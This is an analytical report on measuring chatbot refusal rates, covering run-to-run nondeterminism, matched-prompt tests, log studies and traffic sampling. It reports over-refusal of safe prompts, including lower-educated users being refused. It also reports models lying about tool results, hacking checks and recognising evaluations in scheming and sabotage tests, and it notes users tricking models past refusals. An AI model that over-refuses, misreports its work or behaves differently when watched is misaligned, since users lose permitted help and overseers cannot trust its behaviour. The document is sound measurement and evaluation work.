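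### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

At temperature 0, every prompt should have a *p* of exactly 0 or 1, so one run should be enough. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. They set five hosted models to be as deterministic as possible and ran eight tasks ten times each. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave the same outputs every time on every task. The gap between the best possible and worst possible performance reached 70%, presumably calculated by scoring each question on its best run and then on its worst.

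Atıl and colleagues use two measures of consistency that also apply to refusals, although these tasks didn't measure refusals. The first is the share of questions on which all runs produce identical text. The second is the share on which all runs give the same answer once software has extracted it, which for refusals is one minus the flip rate. The two can differ widely. With Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, Larsen got five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts, but the same label five times for 90.8%. The figures for Llama were 73.4% and 94.9%.

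An experiment by Thinking Machines suggests why. Its researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and other differences followed. A refusal is usually clear from the first few words, so a divergence this late changes the text but not the decision to answer or refuse. Reasoning models may be less consistent in that decision, because their reasoning can diverge before the first visible word.

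The cause was the server's changing batch size. Many engineers had blamed the processors' parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result each time. When the researchers replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models.

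Some of the flips at temperature 0 come from the grader. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for 154 prompts, but Larsen's grader gave mixed labels for 9 of those prompts. At least 9 of the model's 81 flips at that temperature were therefore grading errors. The true number may be higher, because this check can only catch errors on identical texts.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It compares how models treat encoded and plain versions of prompts, with the models always choosing the most likely token. Only 12 to 58% of responses matched exactly from one run to the next, and 1.0 to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. Changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so the study's summary measure of the difference between harmful and benign prompts moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. The paper treats this variation as a limit on the differences it can detect,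 since a difference of 0.02 between two models, for example, could come from repeating the test.

A company with its own servers could remove this variation completely and still get a misleading refusal rate. If the product runs at temperature 1 and one user in five gets a reply that opens with "Sorry", a repeatable test at temperature 0 can record no refusals. Temperature 0 is useful for checking whether a change to the model or its instructions has altered a response, but the refusal rate for users has to be measured at the settings they get.

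GPT-5, like the recent Claude Opus models, does not let users choose the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). The study ran GPT-5 three times on the same software-testing task. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, but only 33 of the 43 requirements yielded the same number of valid test cases in every run.

### Larger commercial models

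Larsen leaves open whether larger models flip as often. There is little repeated-run data on refusals by large commercial models, and the clearest example covers a single prompt. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Through the API at temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in the next, and otherwise gave a score of about 17. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but never refused through the API, where it gave a score of 25.

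GPT-5.1 was thus inconsistent under settings that should have made it give the same answer each time, and a tester who had asked only once would most likely have recorded no refusal. The fall from six refusals to three could be due to chance. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of its 20 runs. The paper interprets this as a decline in willingness to refuse, which is plausible but not certain, because a model that refused 15% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of not refusing in 20 runs. Opus refused in all 15 of its runs, but a 95% interval for its refusal probability still extends down to about 78%.

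In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1's average score covers only the runs that returned a number, which makes the model look more willing than it was. A tester can avoid this by publishing every run. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on 141 prompts about biological research, stores the text, trial number and seed of each response, so other researchers can calculate how often a model refused each prompt or relabel the responses under another rule.

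Testing one prompt can show that a large model can flip between refusing and complying, but not how many prompts it flips on. The models tested have also since been replaced. An estimate for a current model would need hundreds of prompts, both harmless and harmful, each run repeatedly at the product's own settings.

### Repeated requests in real logs

Conversation logs contain a natural version of this experiment, because users often send the same text as someone else or resend their own. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses these repeats to estimate whether a refusal drives users away. Its data are 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, recorded between 2023 and 2025, from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

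In one of these logs, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with exactly the same request, for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotizes another. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Of the 45 pairs among the ten conversations, 9 (20%) had different outcomes, close to the 18% expected at *p* = 0.9. WildChat ran almost all of its conversations at temperature 1, so this sort of variation is unsurprising.

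Kireyev looks only at first messages that an automatic moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. For each conversation the data show whether the model's first response was a refusal (*T* = 1) and whether the user then sent another message. The quantity of interest is

$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

*Y*(1) is whether the user would continue after a refusal, and *Y*(0) is whether the same user would continue after an answer. Nobody can observe both, so the method estimates the missing one from similar conversations. It turns each first message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds the moderation score. Statistical models then predict how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal and after an answer. For one user who left after being refused the *Encanto* request, the models predicted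 a 29% chance of continuing after an answer, so that conversation counts as evidence of a loss.

A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response. With Koala 13B, an early open chatbot, users who got refusals were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation than users who got answers. After the adjustment, the gap was 3 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

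Kireyev made 19 comparisons, each covering one model in one set of conversations, and 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of these 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message, by amounts ranging from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o on a deliberately risky sample to 17.4 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop for GPT-4o was 7.6 points on general traffic, so the size of the effect depends on who is using the model as well as on the model.

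All of this assumes that, once the embedding and the moderation score are the same, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. That is fairly convincing for exact duplicates at a fixed temperature, but weaker for prompts that are merely similar. In one matched pair, the first prompt requests "something bad" to say when cursing at neighbours and the second requests "something harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. A model might reasonably treat the two differently. A user who is unusually determined to continue might also include a trick for getting round refusals, which the embedding might not capture. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 comparisons, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts before the result lost statistical significance.

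The logs also suggest that chance decides only a minority of refusals. In the nine WildChat comparisons among the 13, a program used only each prompt's embedding and moderation score to predict refusals. Given one refused and one answered conversation, it would rate the refused one as more likely to be refused 88 to 95% of the time. Most prompts must therefore have had a chance of refusal well above or well below 50%. The method stops working when a model is too predictable. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of its risky prompts, and there were so few comparable answers that Kireyev left it out of the main results.

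Sending another message doesn't mean that a user was satisfied. Kireyev had a language model classify what people wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the refusing model into answering. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply was often the content it had just refused to write.

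## The same request in other words, languages and settings

In Kireyev's logs, most users who wrote another message after a refusal repeated or reworded their request. If a reworded request gets an answer, the new wording may be the reason, or the model's response may have changed by chance. Trying each wording once isn't enough to tell which, but a tester can find out by choosing the wordings in advance and running each several times.

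### When two requests are equivalent

Unlike repeating a prompt, a matched test changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the language, and checks whether the decision changes too. This assumes that the two requests are equivalent, meaning they ask for the same thing and the applicable policy requires the same decision on both.

| Detail changed | What the tester assumes | When the assumption fails |
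|---|---|---|
| Wording | The new words ask for the same thing | They add a purpose, a detail or a hint of intent |
| Language | The translation keeps the meaning, and the same rules apply | The law differs where people speak that language |
| User's stated identity | The policy treats both users alike | The identity matters, as when a child asks how to buy alcohol |
| System prompt | Both sets of instructions permit the request | One of them limits the product to homework help |
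| Position in a conversation | The earlier turns are irrelevant | They reveal what the user plans to do |

When the assumption fails, a different decision may be correct. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes that included a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether models respect copyright. The Canadian team worked on the Cantonese version and judged the responses by the rules that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A model could therefore have been right to refuse the English prompt and answer the Cantonese one.

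### Building a matched test

The tester first writes several versions of each request. People who know the policy and the languages then remove any versions that aren't equivalent, preferably before they see the model's responses.

A language model can do some of the work of checking whether translated prompts keep the intent of the originals, but it makes strange mistakes. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, used one to check partly translated prompts, and it rejected 24 English prompts about copyrighted works that were identical to the originals. Strict checking also changes what the test covers. Of the 300 harmful prompts in their sample, 190 passed every check in every version, but none of the 45 copyright prompts did. Copyright requests were by far the most unstable kind in Larsen's repeated runs, so a test without them may make models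 look more consistent than they are.

Next, the tester runs every version several times and compares the disagreement between versions with the disagreement between runs of one version. Suppose a model refuses version A with probability $p_A$ and version B with probability $p_B$. The chance that one run of each gives different decisions is

$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

Two runs of the same version also disagree sometimes, and the average chance of this for A and B is $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$. Subtracting it leaves the part that comes from the change of version:

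$$(p_A - p_B)^2$$

If a model refuses wording A of a request 90% of the time and wording B 60% of the time, single runs of A and B disagree 42% of the time. Two runs of the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, so changing the wording adds only 9 percentage points. A tester who ran each wording once and blamed every disagreement on the wording would greatly overestimate how much disagreement it causes.

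Small numbers of runs can also suggest an effect that isn't there. Suppose a model refuses one wording in 7 of 10 runs and another in 4 of 10. If the wording made no difference, the 11 refusals and 9 answers would be split between the two groups at random. A random split into two groups of ten produces a gap of three or more refusals about 37% of the time, so the result is compatible with chance. It's also compatible with a large effect, such as true refusal rates of 80% and 40%. With 70 refusals in 100 runs against 40 in 100, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would produce a gap that wide.

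### Similar words and different words

Some matched tests pair requests that look alike but require opposite decisions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. The safe questions come in ten types, including figures of speech, video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

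The models that Röttger and colleagues tested with XSTest often refused safe questions because of an alarming word, regardless of what it meant in context. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of 25 questions about safe contexts such as games and sports. GPT-4 did much better overall but fully refused 52% of questions about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous contexts in the models' safety training. These models are old. XSTest's prompts are also short English questions of a few kinds, so a good score doesn't show that a model avoids over-refusal elsewhere.

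In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) test models on the same unsafe requests in different forms. They collected 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and rewrote each in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 more prompts. The variants include questions, slang, misspellings and translations. The table shows the share of original prompts that four of the models complied with, and how many percentage points some of the variants raised or lowered that share.

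| Model | Original prompts | Question | Slang | Misspellings | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +5 | +2 | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +1 | +8 | +34 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +12 | +8 | +56 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +2 | +7 | −49 |

Each figure comes from one response per prompt, so changes of one or two points may well be due to chance. The larger changes probably aren't, but they don't follow a single pattern. For example, slang made GPT-4o more compliant and Mistral less compliant.

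Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal unless it gives substantial help, so nonsense and replies that only repeat the request count as refusals. Mistral struggled with Tamil, so its 49-point drop in that language doesn't show that it was more careful. A model that learns better Tamil could therefore appear to become less safe. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so it can't detect over-refusal.

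The gap between languages also appears in a newer model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with 34.7% of SORRY-Bench requests in Tamil, compared with 15.6% in French and 16.9% in simplified Chinese, which are both close to its rate on the original prompts.

### Other languages

Vij and colleagues used more careful translations. Native speakers checked the prompts, and human annotators made the final decision on whether each response was acceptable. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Results in the other languages were generally a little worse than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. Privacy was an exception, where English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

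When the verdicts in English and another language differed, the institutes attributed over 80% of the mismatches to real differences in the responses rather than to the annotators' subjectivity. But each language was run only once, and two English runs would also have produced some real differences. In the Cantonese comparison, prompts with an acceptable response only in English were as common as prompts with one only in Cantonese. Chance could produce that pattern, and so could a language effect that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Repeated runs would distinguish the two explanations.

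Zhou and colleagues controlled the translation more tightly by splitting each harmful request into the instruction and the harmful content. They translated one of these into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. Both versions therefore mix the same two languages, although the amount of translated text can differ. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences in refusal rate were about 5.3 percentage points each, or a net ten prompts out of 190, and the fourth was close to zero. None was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, which raises the standard of evidence for each comparison. Without such a correction, twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

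Mistral Small 4 had a difference of 13.7 points in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). The difference remained significant after correction for all twelve tests, and a different grader's scores gave 12.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini's differences were within two points of zero. The Mistral result came from an exploratory extension of the study and needs replication, but it's good evidence that a model's refusals can depend on which part of a sentence is in which language.

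All of these tests use mainly harmful prompts. *HealMed* (2026) instead counts explicit refusals of harmless medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 responses per model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. If each language had an equal share of the questions, those two account for 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions and Gemini-3-Flash none, so the newer models show almost no gap between languages, at least under this narrow definition of refusal, which excludes any reply with substantive information.

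### Who is asking

The correct answer to a multiple-choice science question doesn't depend on who asks it, so such questions can test whether a model treats users differently based on who they say they are. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 questions about science and common misconceptions, and ran the experiment four times. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated user who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

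Claude sometimes told these users that a question was outside their experience, although it answered the same question for others. A user's limited schooling might justify a simpler explanation, but not withholding the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, many of them written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect.

Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect. In three of their six versions the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no introduction and gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English. Under their broad definition, which includes requests for clarification, Gemma's refusal rates were:

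| Version | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced as Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| Introduced as White | 455 | 20.7% |
| Introduced as Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no introduction | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no introduction | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no introduction | 18 | 0.8% |

Adding an introduction that gave the user's race as White, along with his sex and job, raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 20.7%. Changing "White" to "Black" in that introduction raised it by another 8 points.

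Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety behaviour, but the table doesn't support this for AAVE. The rate for AAVE is slightly above that of standard English without an introduction, which is the fairer comparison, though far below that of the users who introduced themselves as Black. Only Singlish had a clearly lower rate than standard English, and the test used a single instruction sentence to represent the dialect, so something else about that sentence could be the cause. A stronger test would use many sentences in each dialect, written or checked by native speakers.

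Gemma refused 706 sentence openings for some profiles and completed them for others. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each profile got only one response per opening.

### System prompts and long conversations

A company may use a system prompt to forbid things that the model would otherwise do, so many differences in refusals between system prompts are intentional. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt, which emphasised safety, and 14% without it. The model should have made the same decisions on these questions in both settings, because an instruction to be safe gives no reason to refuse a question about where to buy a can of coke.

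Position in a conversation is harder to test because there are so many possible histories. A tester can send a request as the first message and again after 20 unrelated turns, but needs to try several histories because any one of them may have peculiar effects. The tester also needs to check that none of the earlier turns gives the model a reason to decide differently.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders, usually keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Changing the order alone could shift the ratings considerably, even at temperature 0. The researchers also gave models 100 rewordings of each question, which two of them had checked and improved. Rewording significantly increased the variation in ratings for the four models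 with at least 50 billion parameters, but not for the smaller ones. These results are a reason to vary position and wording in refusal tests, but they are not an estimate of how much refusals would change, because the models were giving ratings on a five-point scale rather than deciding whether to refuse.

### Consistency and correctness

A model that always refuses or always answers is perfectly consistent. Its flip rate is zero, and it makes the same decision in every language, for every user and at every point in a conversation. A company that rewards consistency alone could therefore end up with either kind of model.

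Measuring over-refusal on permitted requests together with wrongful compliance on forbidden ones avoids this. XSTest's two sets of prompts provide both figures:

| Model | Safe prompts: full refusals | Unsafe prompts: full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 3.5% |
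| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Imaginary model that always refuses | 100% | 0% |

The table leaves out partial refusals, which made up another 21.6% of Llama 2's responses to safe prompts with the original system prompt.

A tester can also score matched pairs, giving a point only if the model answers the safe prompt and refuses its unsafe counterpart. A model that always answers or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

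The same problem affects comparisons between users. If Gemma's response to every user had been a request for the full prompt, the gap between Black and White users would have disappeared, but only because both refusal rates would have been 100% and nobody would have received a completed sentence.

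## Choosing which conversations to check

XSTest can show that a model refuses 14% of 250 safe prompts, but not how many people a chatbot turns away each day, because nobody knows how much of the chatbot's traffic resembles those prompts. A company that wants the daily number has to check conversations from its own traffic, and how it picks them limits what it can learn.

The company can pick only from its sampling frame, which is the set of conversations left after all exclusions. It may have deleted some conversations, promised not to read others, and lack the software to process a few more. If a share *e* of the traffic lies outside the frame, the refusal rate for all traffic is

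$$r = (1-e)\,r_{\text{in}} + e\,r_{\text{out}}$$

and even a perfect sample measures only $r_{\text{in}}$. Suppose 30% of conversations lie outside the frame, and the model refuses in 1% of the conversations inside it and 3% of those outside. The overall rate is 1.6%, but a company that checks ten million conversations from the frame will still report 1%.

Companies and outside testers get their cases from five main sources:

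| Source of cases | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample of traffic | The refusal rate for the whole frame | Few cases on any rare topic |
| Stratified sample with known weights | The rate for each topic and, after weighting, for the whole frame | Wrong weights give a wrong overall rate |
| Conversations flagged by a monitor | How the model handled the flagged conversations | No information about the rest |
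| Fixed test prompts | The rate on those prompts, for comparing models or dates | Users may rarely send anything similar |
| User complaints | Whether a problem exists, and what it looks like | No count of the conversations that went well |

A uniform random sample gives every unit in the frame the same chance of selection, so the company has to decide first whether the unit is a message or a conversation. If it draws user messages, a conversation with 40 of them is 40 times as likely to contribute a case as a conversation with one. Drawing messages is right for measuring the refusal rate per turn, but to measure the rate per conversation, the company should draw whole conversations.

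### Weighting a sample of risky topics

Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a month, and software classifies 1% of them as being about risky subjects such as weapons and drugs. A uniform sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, too few to say much about them. The company could instead draw 600 conversations from the risky group and 400 from everything else. In a stratified sample like this, the company divides the traffic into groups (strata) and draws at random within each.

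| | Risky topics | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the traffic | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations in the sample | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Refusals in the sample | 198 (33%) | 2 (0.5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Conversations that each sampled one represents | 16.7 | 2,475 | |
| Estimated refusals in the traffic | 3,300 | 4,950 | 8,250 (0.8%) |

The model refused in 20% of the sample, but that figure mostly reflects the company's decision to look at risky topics. To estimate the rate for all traffic, the company multiplies each group's refusal rate by the group's share of the traffic and adds the results:

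$$\hat{r} = 0.01 \times 0.33 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00825$$

The weighted estimate is about 0.8%, so anyone who quoted the 20% as the chatbot's refusal rate would exaggerate it 24 times.

The 0.8% estimate is less certain than a sample of 1,000 might suggest, because two conversations account for 60% of the estimated refusals. For 2 refusals in 400 conversations, the 95% interval is about 0.06% to 1.8%. Even if the figure for risky topics were exact, the overall rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.1%.

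For the overall rate, this sample is actually worse than a uniform one of the same size. Its standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for a uniform sample of 1,000. The most precise design makes each group's sample size proportional to

$$W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$$

where $W_h$ is the group's share of the traffic and $r_h$ its refusal rate. Here that means about 63 risky conversations and 937 others, which lowers the standard error to 0.24 points. The company has to guess the refusal rates in advance, perhaps from last month's check. The 600 risky conversations are still worth having if it mainly wants to know how the model handles risky topics.

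The topic labels don't have to be accurate. If the software files some questions about water pistols under weapons, the weighted estimate is still unbiased, as long as the company knows how many conversations are in each group and draws at random within it. Outdated or guessed weights are a bigger problem. If the risky share has risen from 1% to 3% since the company last counted, the true rate is about 1.5%, but the estimate using the old weights will be 0.8%.

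### Sampling what a monitor flags

Many companies already run monitors that scan traffic for dangerous material, but reviewing only the conversations they flag can overstate how often a model refuses harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors flag the harmful requests a model refuses more often than the ones it answers.

Reading only the conversations that a monitor flags can bias a sample. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses 800 and answers 200. The monitor flags 600 of the refused requests and 60 of the answered ones. A reviewer who reads only flagged requests will find that the model refused 91% of them, although it refused 80% of all 1,000. The reviewer will also miss 140 of the 200 requests that the model wrongly answered.

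Flagged conversations are also a poor sample for measuring over-refusal, because a monitor built to find danger usually won't flag a plainly harmless request, even if the model refused it by mistake. The company can fix both problems by adding a random sample of unflagged conversations. The monitor's records give the size of each group, so the company can weight them in the same way as the risky and ordinary topics.

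### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most detailed published design for checking real traffic. Before a new model's release, Williams and colleagues gave it the openings of old ChatGPT conversations and had it write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and ran an automated audit to search for new ones. They generated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

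The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 used GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

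The study has no category for over-refusal, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests. The closest category is "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of doing the task. Some of those replies would be refusals under a broad definition. GPT-5.4 showed confirmation hacking in 17.6 of every 100,000 replies, down from 45 for GPT-5.2, and the simulation had predicted 22.6.

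Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused models to misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero failures, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism narrows the simulation's lead considerably, to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The simulation's one miss was serious, because it predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

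Forecasting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

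The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools, which anyone relying on GPT-5.2's rates would have missed. However, it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth, and its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Overall, it did no better than assuming the rates would stay the same. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which gives a lot of weight to large errors in common categories, was slightly worse.

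Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer than last month's figures in 8 of 11. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those categories. Nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. The simulation is probably useful in practice as a warning that something may be about to change, which last month's figures cannot give.

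The researchers traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in the live product, so any large difference in rates had to come from the replay. Differences introduced by the replay explained most of the biggest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which OpenAI has since corrected.

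Replaying a conversation is particularly difficult when the model uses tools, because websites or files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model simulated the tools. When this simulator had no extra information, another model trying to identify the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, records of past tool use and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

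### Changes to the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests so that they could not quietly adjust them to fit the results. They still changed the analysis twice, but published the results of each version. Each *p*-value below is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no real advantage.

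| Version | Closer than hard prompts | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 7 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.13) | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) |
| 20 April, after release but with the results unseen | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) |
| Final, corrected after seeing the results | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) |

The April version used a more realistic replay. After looking at the results, the researchers found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. Their estimates from the hard prompts contained an error, and someone had copied a figure for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

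These corrections were right, but they weaken the evidence. The only forecasts made entirely before the release didn't clearly beat either rival. The final advantage over the hard prompts is just significant at the usual 5% level, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the results. The study shows the method is promising, but a stronger test would be another release with no changes along the way.

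A company could use the same design to forecast refusals by adding a grader for them, since OpenAI describes it as a general technique for any property of a deployed model. However, each opening includes the old model's replies. If the old model refused and the user reworded the request, that refusal is in the new model's context and may make it more likely to refuse as well. Using only first messages would avoid this, but would miss refusals that arise later in a conversation. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

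### What the exclusions hide

The simulation's sampling frame was much narrower than all ChatGPT traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and users of the coding tool Codex. Their software could not process file attachments, so they excluded conversations that contained them.

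Most of these exclusions protect users, but each could distort a measurement of refusals. People who opt out or use a temporary chat may be asking about something private, such as an illness or a crime, and a model may refuse such questions more often than usual. Someone who uploads a blood test or a contract probably wants medical or legal advice. API traffic comes from products with other system prompts, so its refusal rates may differ from ChatGPT's.

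Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large these effects are, because the paper doesn't give the excluded share of traffic or any rates for it. The comparison after release doesn't show them either, because it used the same sampling frame as the forecast. The two figures could agree perfectly and both be wrong for ChatGPT as a whole. A company can at least publish the size of each excluded group. It may also be able to compute simple statistics for excluded conversations, such as how often a classifier blocked a request, without anyone reading the text.

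A company can widen the set of conversations it samples from by keeping more of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days. One of its stated reasons was to reduce false positives. The rule makes it possible to check conversations that would otherwise have been lost. But at least one outside tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

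### Tests that a model can recognise

Fixed test prompts have no privacy problem, and a company can send the same set to every new model. But a model may recognise the prompts as a test and behave better than usual.

Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in several ways. In one, separate copies of the model sorted complete exchanges into real use and evaluation, and recognised nearly all of the conventional tests. The copies' reasoning suggests they relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They also mistook roughly 5% of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

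The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering for explicit mentions of being evaluated. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of a group of tests for scheming (deceiving or working against the people in charge). Such mentions are more worrying because they show the model considering that it might be in a test as it decides what to do.

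One of the tests in that group measured over-refusal. When asked, the copies of GPT-5.2 identified all 318 of the test's exchanges as evaluations, but references to being evaluated appeared in the reasoning behind only two of the answers. In a test of whether the model would sabotage safety research, they appeared in 44%. Recognizing an evaluation may therefore distort refusal tests less than tests of deception, although a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily include everything that affects its answer.

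If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, a set of harmful prompts will underestimate how often it wrongly complies in real use. Testers can reduce the risk by writing prompts the way users do, with typos and missing context, or by taking them from real traffic. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests already use prompts from traffic.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

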